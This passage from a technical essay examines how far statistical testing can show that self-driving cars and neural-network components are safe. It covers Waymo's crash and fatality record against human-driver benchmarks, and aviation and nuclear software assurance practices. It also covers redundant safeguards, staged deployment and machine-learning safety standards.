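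For injuries, then, the cars have met the target that RAND expected would take a 100-car fleet more than seven years. This was possible because the fleet grew far larger and the improvement was much bigger than 20%. An exact test on injuries needs only about 8 million miles to show an improvement of 80%.

Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, have confirmed part of this result. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the crash reports that US regulators require of self-driving car companies. After removing duplicates and unsuitable cases, they read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of them to the police.

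Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that passed this filter in 50 million miles through the end of 2024. Human drivers on similar roads in the same urban areas would have had about 203. The crash rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from only two crashes in about half a million miles. The exact confidence interval for Austin runs from 87% below the human rate to almost four times it, which is too wide to show whether Waymo was safer than human drivers there.

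### How far to trust the human benchmark

Waymo's percentages depend on the human crash rate as much as on Waymo's own. In San Francisco, the hub puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. One reason for the difference is that the hub adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which multiplies the reported rate by about 1.5. Another is that Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas the hub weights each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. Waymo (2025) states that this weighting alone raised the human benchmarks by 18% to 29% across its cities in 2024.

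Both adjustments are reasonable, because robotaxis drive more in dense districts, where people crash more often, and they report small injuries that human drivers often don't. But the adjustments greatly affect the size of the claimed safety advantage. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco is 47% lower than the IIHS benchmark, not 90% lower. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its figure includes injuries that never reached a police report.

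The serious-injury result would hold even if the benchmark were far too high. The self-driving cars had three such crashes, against a benchmark of 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The interval would include "no improvement" only if human drivers would have had fewer than nine, which would make the benchmark more than six times too high.

The count of three also needs checking, because the hub counts a crash as serious only if a police report describes an injury as incapacitating or fatal, and it leaves the crash out until it can obtain the report. Using the different scale in the companies' own reports to the regulator, Teoh and colleagues found two serious crashes among Waymo's driverless cars up to 2024. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm's review of the federal files, found four more from June 2025 to July 2026 and also describes two fatal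 crashes in 2025.

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces an account from the June 2026 reports of a crash labelled serious. A fast-moving SUV hit a Waymo car stopped at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

If all eight crashes counted, the reduction would be 86%, with an interval of 73% to 94%. That probably understates the reduction, since the human benchmark includes only injuries that the police graded as serious. Waymo's advantage in serious crashes is therefore well established, though its exact size is uncertain.

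Other criticisms concern what the comparison means:

- Empty cars have nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars had no occupants when they crashed. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries.
- The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this average does not make a car "safe", and that comparing it with how well a person could drive is a separate question.
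- The average also includes old vehicles. According to Waymo, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than for recent models, so vehicle age seems to matter little.
- The cars drive in places chosen for them. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see their restriction to mapped urban roads as a limit of the data. The benchmarks leave out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

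The restriction to certain places matters most for RAND's forecast. Kalra and Paddock calculated distances for cars that can drive wherever a person can, and the death rate they used covers rural roads, motorways and bad weather. Waymo's miles come from a different operational profile. They are good evidence about robotaxis in five urban areas, but they can't establish the failure rate of the same cars on an icy mountain road.

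### Fatal crashes alone

The hub gives no separate comparison for fatal crashes because Waymo considers its mileage too small for a significant result. The IIHS data allow a rough comparison. Human drivers in the study areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about six involvements over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

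Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes before July 2026. The first was a collision of several vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, which NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. (An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but it had a safety driver.) In the second, in Tempe in September 2025, a motorcycle struck the rear corner of a slow-moving Waymo car, and another vehicle then hit the rider. Reyes found no evidence establishing that a Waymo car caused either death.

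Two crashes instead of six is a 67% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 96% fewer crashes to 21% more. Human drivers would have had a 6.3% chance of having two or fewer crashes, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Excluding a single crash would make the improvement statistically significant. Waymo says the car in Tempe was turning and yielding in a parking lot, and Teoh and colleagues excluded crashes on private property. Without the Tempe crash, the chance would fall to 1.8%.

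Waymo's fatal crash rate should be compared with a human rate that also counts vehicles in fatal crashes, such as the 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's two fatal crashes amount to 0.74 per 100 million miles, which is 67% lower. RAND's benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles counts people killed, so using it would make the reduction look like 32%. If two human-driven cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person, there is one death in 200 miles but two cars in a fatal crash. A Waymo car that has the same collision after 100 miles adds one car in a fatal crash and only 100 miles, because the other car's miles don't count towards Waymo's total.

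With two fatal crashes, an exact test against this benchmark needs 286 million miles. In its June update, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so the cars would have reached that distance in late July. On 7 August, another vehicle in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an unoccupied Waymo car, as Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports. With three fatal crashes, the test needs 352 million miles. A tester who looked at the record at the end of July could have declared the cars safer than people, and one who looked two weeks later could not. (The hub does not yet list Dallas among its locations, so its miles would have to count as well.)

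The serious-injury result suggests that the cars also prevent deaths, since the same kinds of collision cause both. However, the reduction varies by type of crash. The hub shows 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (15 instead of 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The effect on deaths depends on which types of crash kill people, and two fatal crashes are too few to show which types those are.

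### Miles for one version of the software

The 271 million miles also come from many versions of the software. Templeton predicted that until fleets became massive, no fixed version would be tested for hundreds of millions of miles, because developers would release a new one long before then. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, as researchers have done for automatic emergency braking and other safety systems. This gives an average over past versions, weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown. The average fairly describes the service's record so far, but it is weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

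At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drives about 17 million miles on a version that stays in service for a month. If nobody dies, the developers can claim at 95% confidence only that the version causes fewer than 17 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 16 times RAND's human rate. To show that a version is no more deadly than human drivers, they would have to keep it in service unchanged for nearly 16 months without a death.

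One version drives just about enough miles to show that it has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. On the hub's benchmark, human drivers would have one such crash every 4.7 million miles, so 14 million miles without any would show an improvement. The fleet can drive that far in three and a half weeks. But a version that had one serious-injury crash in the month would fail the test, even if it were much safer than human drivers.

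For deaths, evidence about the latest version therefore has to come partly from its predecessors, with the same doubts as after any retraining.

### From miles to hours

Dividing by RAND's average speed of 25 miles per hour puts these results on the same scale as the limits for aircraft and industrial systems. The human death rate becomes

1.09×10^-8 per mile × 25 miles per hour ≈ 2.7×10^-7 per hour

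The human death rate per hour of driving is in Butler and Finelli's moderate reliability region, just outside the ultra-high range. Waymo's 271 million miles come to about 11 million hours of driving. Even if no fatal crash had occurred in that time, it would only have been enough to show a rate below 2.8×10^-7 per hour, which is about the same as the human rate.

The table gives the failure-free distance for several hourly limits and the time Waymo's fleet would take at 4 million miles a week.

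| Limit, failures per hour | Compared with the human death rate | Failure-free miles at 95% confidence | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 3.7 times higher | 75 million | 4 months |
| 2.7×10^-7 | the same | 275 million | 16 months |
| 10^-7 | 2.7 times lower | 750 million | 3.6 years |
| 10^-8 | 27 times lower | 7.5 billion | 36 years |
| 10^-9 | 270 times lower | 75 billion | 360 years |

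The conversion from miles to hours depends on the speed, but no plausible speed changes the conclusion. At 40 miles per hour, the human death rate would be 4.4×10^-7 per hour, and demonstrating a rate below 10^-9 per hour would take 120 billion miles.

A bigger fleet would shorten the test. Americans drive 75 billion miles in about nine days, so if every car in the country ran the same software, its makers could soon find out whether it met the limit of 10^-9 per hour, but only by exposing the whole country to it.

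The two kinds of target differ just as much when measured in deaths. Suppose self-driving cars drove all of America's 3 trillion miles a year, again at 25 miles per hour. If they were 20% safer than human drivers, about 26,000 people would die each year. If fatal failures occurred at a rate of 10^-9 per hour, about 120 would. A car can therefore be 20% safer than a human driver and still fall far short of what engineers demand of a flight-control system.

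Not every Waymo crash is a dangerous failure of the system, because other road users cause many of them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Among the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues judged a Waymo car to be the main contributor in five and possibly in another five. Over 50 million miles, that is between 2.5×10^-6 and 5×10^-6 such crashes per hour.

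Most of the 64 crashes injured nobody, and the cars have probably improved since 2024. The crash rate is also for the whole service, including the sensors, conventional software and staff who advise the cars remotely, so it can't be assigned to any one network. But it is thousands of times higher than 10^-9 per hour. The 50 million miles were enough to show both that Waymo's cars crashed far less often than people and that, as complete systems, they did not meet an ultra-low limit on crashes of this kind.

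## What can be done when the target cannot be tested

A flight-control system has to meet a fixed limit on its failure rate, and no feasible test can show that it does. Regulators still have to decide whether the aircraft may fly. They can judge how the developers worked, require less of the software, drop the numerical limit, release the system in stages, or keep the software out of flight control.

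### Judging the process

Aviation applies the numerical target to the aircraft and judges its software by how developers produce it. In the 1980s, the committee behind the industry's software guidance looked for a way to set numerical requirements for the errors that remain after verification. In a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote, it concluded that existing methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" at the level required. The guidance therefore gives no error probabilities. Instead, it lists what developers have to do and document, with more requirements when a possible failure is more severe. For the most critical software, for example, tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The 2011 edition, DO-178C, repeats the conclusion about the available methods. In a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, it also states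 that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini object that this approach requires a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, accepts a method that falls far short of proving it. Even if nobody can check the requirement, it matters for more than future lawsuits, because it usually comes from a risk analysis of the whole aircraft. If the software isn't shown to meet its share, the aircraft isn't shown to meet its overall target. Littlewood and Strigini want analysts at least to repeat the calculation with pessimistic values for the software. If the evidence for one of the hundred failure conditions in the Concorde budget supports only 10^-5 per hour, the total could be a hundred times the 10^-7 allowed.

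Daniels and Tudor respond by citing the service record. In 2021 there were 27,012 commercial jets in service, and in nearly 30 years nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under this guidance but failed to implement its requirements correctly. That is better evidence than anyone had in 1993. If each jet flew 3,300 hours a year, as in Littlewood and Strigini's example, the present fleet would need about 34 years to log three billion hours. The record is therefore close to supporting a failure rate in the 10^-9 range for the average aircraft, although it is much weaker evidence about any one new program.

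It also leaves out faulty requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software applied full nose-down trim after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor conclude that developers should concentrate on writing better requirements.

This is awkward for learned components, which seldom have complete written requirements. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) lists the steps of an ordinary safety process that don't work for them. For example, engineers can't trace a wrong output to its cause or review all of a network's internal logic. Aviation software has a good record because of a process that engineers can only partly apply to a neural network.

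No one can infer a failure rate from the development process either. Some certification schemes imply that following the practices for the highest integrity level gives confidence in a rate below one failure in a billion hours. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) finds that such claims "have no scientific basis". It recommends that developers state which properties they claim and how dependable each one is, then show how the evidence supports each claim.

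### Asking less of the component

British nuclear regulators instead limit the reliability that a safety case can claim for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance from 1991 under which safety cases could never assume a failure probability lower than 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), published by the current regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, still gives 10^-4 as the best that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. It allows that better software engineering could one day support a lower figure, and its next major review is due in December 2026.

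Testing can support a claimed failure probability of 10^-4 per demand, which takes about 46,000 failure-free tests for 99% confidence. Without a robust justification, the operator can claim a probability no lower than about 0.3, or three failures in every ten emergencies. To claim a lower probability, the operator has to show that the developers worked to a high standard and that an independent team has examined the finished product.

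Other equipment has to provide the rest of the safety. If the most important functions need diverse safety systems and one of those systems uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without a computer. It also tells inspectors to be wary of operators who multiply several modest claims for low-integrity computer systems. Together, such systems should get credit for no better than about one failure in ten.

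The same approach can work for a network. Suppose a driverless truck in a mine uses a network to spot people and vehicles in its path, and encounters one about once an hour. The truck must average no more than 10^-7 collisions per hour. Demonstrating this by testing the whole truck would take 30 million hours without a collision. Instead, the engineers run ten trucks for about four months, each with someone in the cab ready to brake. If the network misses nothing in 30,000 independent encounters, its failure probability is below 10^-4 per encounter at 95% confidence.

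A laser scanner serves as the safeguard. It stops the truck whenever anything comes closer than a fixed distance, and it has its own short program. After 3,000 staged encounters without a failure, its failure probability is below 10^-3, also at 95% confidence. The truck hits something only if both fail:

P(collision) = P(network fails) × P(scanner fails, given that the network has failed)

If the second factor is 10^-3, the product is 10^-7 per encounter. At one encounter an hour, the truck just meets its limit. Confidence in the combined figure is at least 90%.

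The staged encounters measured how often the scanner fails on encounters in general, but the formula requires its failure probability on the encounters that the network misses. If thick dust blinds the camera and the scanner together, and the scanner fails on one in ten of the network's misses, the truck hits something 10^-5 times per hour, a hundred times the limit. As with other redundant channels, measuring the second factor directly would take as much testing as the full test, because collecting 3,000 of the network's misses would take 30 million encounters.

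The engineers therefore need an argument for independence that doesn't rest on counting failures. The National Research Council considers this easiest when components are physically separate, for example on different processors with no shared memory. This separation prevents one program from corrupting the other, but dust could still affect both devices. The engineers could design the scanner to stop the truck whenever its signal degrades, and test that behaviour separately. They would have to do the same for every other condition that could affect both devices, and they might overlook one.

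The result also depends on how often the truck needs protection. The National Research Council describes a protection system that is allowed to fail once in a thousand demands because designers expect at most ten demands a year. If demands are more frequent than expected, the operator should take the system out of service or protect it in some other way until someone has reassessed it. Likewise, if the truck moves to a busier pit with ten encounters an hour, its collision rate rises tenfold even though the software has not changed.

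The main drawback is unnecessary stops. The National Research Council suggests that a railway signal might wrongly show "stop" once in 10,000 hours, but wrongly show "go" only once in 100 million hours. That is a good trade-off where stopping is safe. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that dangerous situations on public roads can be too complex for a simple monitor to detect or resolve. Makers also want their cars to reach the destination about as fast as human drivers would.

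The monitor in a car may therefore have to be complicated too, and perhaps learned. Salako and Muhammad describe a design in which one channel plans the drive, a checker can reject the plan, and a fallback channel brings the car to a state of minimal risk. They warn against records that count the checker's errors without separating missed dangers from false alarms, because even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can make a dangerously optimistic claim.

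Morikawa and Matsubara describe a stricter arrangement in which the monitor must meet the full safety requirement and the network is treated as not safety-related. The network then needs no safety testing, but the mine's scanner would have to achieve a failure rate of 10^-7 per encounter on its own.

### Giving up the claim

In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) argues that developers should stop claiming ultra-low failure rates because no available evidence can support them. Even the best statistical testing finds only faults that cause a failure at least once in about 100,000 hours. Nobody has shown a reliable link between following a model of good development and the quality of the product. Rigorous mathematical methods eliminate whole classes of errors, but some defects remain. The best results Ladkin knew of included 0.22 defects per thousand lines in a helicopter landing system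 for ships and 0.04 in a smart-card project, or about six defects in the first program and four in the second. Few of them may have been dangerous, but a developer with such a record can't assume that the next program has none.

Ladkin would give up the claim but still measure. A developer with 300,000 failure-free hours could still claim a failure rate below 10^-5 per hour at 95% confidence, and an assessor could check that claim. This would be more honest than arguing for an accident rate well below one in a million hours. Ladkin reports that when organisations do so, critics who look for mistakes in the argument always find some.

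The bound that testing can support may be too weak to help a regulator decide whether to approve an aircraft. For a fleet that will fly 100 million hours, a bound of 10^-5 per hour leaves open the possibility of 1,000 failures. The regulator then has to refuse the aircraft or approve it on other grounds, as aviation regulators already do. Dropping the ultra-low claim is useful because it shows how far the evidence falls short, but it doesn't make passengers any safer.

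Modest claims can also support a stronger one. Strigini (2025) gave a workshop the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of a mishap is 10^-7 per mission. If the assessment is wrong, the probability might be 10^-2. The figure to believe is then

0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × 10^-2 ≈ 10^-3

Strigini points out that safety analyses often contain material for a backup claim, for example that the probability is at most 10^-4 even if the main argument fails. Replacing 10^-2 with 10^-4 in the formula gives about 10^-5, a hundredfold improvement without further testing. Developers rarely present this material, because someone who treats the main claim as certain has no use for it.

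Such doubt is reasonable even after an expensive assessment. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where the assessment before operation was badly wrong.

### Releasing in stages

An operator can also start small and expand only while nothing goes wrong. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours at t₀ / (t₀ + t). The risk of a failure in the next stage is therefore

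t / (t₀ + t)

Limiting the risk of each stage does not limit the risk of the whole programme. After 1,000 failure-free hours, a stage with a 5% risk of failure can last only 53 hours, and the next can last 55. Going from 1,000 hours to a billion takes about 270 such stages. The chance of completing them all without a failure is 1,000 / 10^9, or one in a million.

Staged release works much better for an assessor who has some reason to think the system may have no dangerous faults at all. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's 2022 paper starts from that belief. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is zero, and let the next stage be k times as long as all operation so far. If x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived until now, the risk of a failure in the next stage is

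(1 − θ)(x − x^(k+1)) / (θ + (1 − θ)x)

The assessor doesn't know x and so uses the value that makes the risk largest. The table compares the results with those for an assessor who has no prior knowledge.

| Next stage, compared with all operation so far | No prior knowledge | 50% confident of no faults | 90% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as long | 9% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
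| Equally long | 50% | 17% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Five times as long | 83% | 35% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Ten times as long | 91% | 40% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

Much of the confidence still comes from the prior, but the prior can be weaker than the claim it supports. An assessor needs to be only 82% confident that the system has no faults to be 95% confident that it will run without failure for as long again as it has already operated.

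A growing fleet uses up this allowance quickly. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years at a factory or mine, which gives 120 vehicle-months without a mishap. With a prior confidence of 92%, it can be 95% confident of another 600 vehicle-months without one. Five vehicles would take ten years to reach that total, but if the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet reaches it in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the safe period above 15 months. If the vehicles keep running without a mishap, the period grows again.

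For cars on public roads, the method covers only early driving. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to believe that such a car is faultless, so they consider a decision maker who is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 10^-8 per kilometre and wants 90% confidence that the trial will have no accident. One car may drive for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third, and the nine can then continue for a little over four months. A rate of 10^-8 is practically the same as zero over such short distances, but this approximation holds only for about a million kilometres, roughly 0.2% of the 275 million miles in RAND's failure-free test.

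A single mishap destroys the confidence built up this way, and Bishop and colleagues leave open how to calculate confidence afterwards. Updates and moves to a new place also weaken the old record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an old record counts when a self-driving car enters a new operating area and must be shown to have a failure probability below 10^-3 per scenario. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old area replace about 120 in the new one. The move is fairly easy because adverse scenarios are less common in the new area (9%) than in the old (14%). The old record would presumably count for less after a move from dry streets to snow.

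Staged release also depends on noticing trouble early. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, a 2024 paper on learned perception for taxiing aircraft, tracks how often a safeguard fails to disengage the network when it should. The count uses the original rule even if operators later let the aircraft stray further before disengaging, so it reveals a gradual loosening of standards. But in one example, two or fewer failures in ten are enough to validate the safeguard, so one that fails half the time would still have a 5% chance of passing. Indicators like this can reveal a serious problem, but they can't confirm a low failure rate.

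The people near the first vehicles bear the risk while the evidence is weakest. Passengers, workers and passers-by can be killed, whereas the maker and its insurers can lose money and later customers benefit from the vehicles' safety record. In a mine, the operator can warn the workers and keep most of them away from the trucks. But pedestrians, such as the one an Uber test car killed in 2018, have no choice about being part of a trial. Whoever authorises the first stage should therefore decide on their behalf how much risk is acceptable, which is a reason not to leave the choice of θ to the maker.

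### Keeping the network out of the role

If nobody can show that a network is safe enough, the most cautious response is not to use it. The National Research Council accepts that it may be impossible to build some systems to an adequate standard with current technology. If a plant or vehicle already meets its risk limit, replacing a working part with a network that nobody can validate could push the risk above that limit, and the only benefit may be to save money.

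The case against using a system that can't be tested to its target is weaker when the system would prevent harm. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of fly-by-wire controls, which can protect an aircraft against some pilot errors. They would weigh such benefits against the fairly low level of reliability that anyone can demonstrate. Excluding every network that can't be shown to meet a failure rate of 10^-9 would also exclude cars that crash far less often than human drivers. According to Delseny and colleagues, engineers have so far applied machine learning only where they thought the benefits were worth the added risk.

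Regulators can exclude networks from the most critical roles and allow them elsewhere. In a 2024 concept paper, the European aviation regulator EASA anticipated limits on approving machine learning in items at the two highest assurance levels. Those levels apply to functions whose failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects.

Keeping a network in a minor role is hard once people find it useful. The National Research Council gives the example of a moving map in the cockpit, which is generally not critical to the flight but which pilots may come to depend on. A crane operator could likewise come to depend on a network that only advises where people are standing. If the operator stops looking, the network's failure to detect a person is as dangerous as it would be if the network controlled the crane, even though its official role is still only to advise.

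### How machine-learning standards treat the numbers

In 2020, Morikawa and Matsubara found that most functional-safety standards did not recommend machine learning in safety-critical systems. Standards bodies have since written documents about machine learning, but these mostly deal with methods and arguments. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to them. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, numerical or otherwise. Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

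Salako and Muhammad describe ISO/PAS 8800 as a framework for building safety claims about AI systems in road vehicles. It adapts and extends ISO 26262, whose numerical targets cover only random hardware failures, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards from functions that work as designed but not well enough. A manufacturer that wants a numerical target for a network's wrong outputs can't use the hardware targets and has to justify its own.

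Morikawa and Matsubara propose to borrow such a number from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people from machinery. If L is the highest tolerable rate of dangerous failures per hour, and the system requests D measurements an hour, the probability P that a measurement falls within the safe range has to satisfy

P > 1 − L / D

For SIL 3, the specification's table allows one measurement in 40 million to fall outside the range. With L at 10^-7, that limit corresponds to four requests an hour. If the system relied on every image from a camera taking ten a second, the limit would be one in 360 billion.

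This gives developers a clear target for each measurement, but it doesn't shorten the test. Showing the SIL 3 figure at 95% confidence takes 120 million independent measurements without a failure. At four measurements an hour, that is 30 million hours, the same as before.

A further assumption about how the errors are distributed reduces the number of measurements needed. In Morikawa and Matsubara's example, a network estimates the distance to an object, and its errors are assumed to follow a bell curve. A tester can then estimate the spread from a few hundred measurements and calculate how often large errors occur. One measurement in 40 million falls more than about 5.6 standard deviations from the average, so if the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, a margin of 56 centimetres is enough.

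That may be reasonable for small measurement errors. But suppose that once in a million measurements the network overlooks a person and reports the distance to the wall behind them. Its failure rate would then be 40 times the limit, and a test of 1,000 measurements would have a 99.9% chance of missing the problem.
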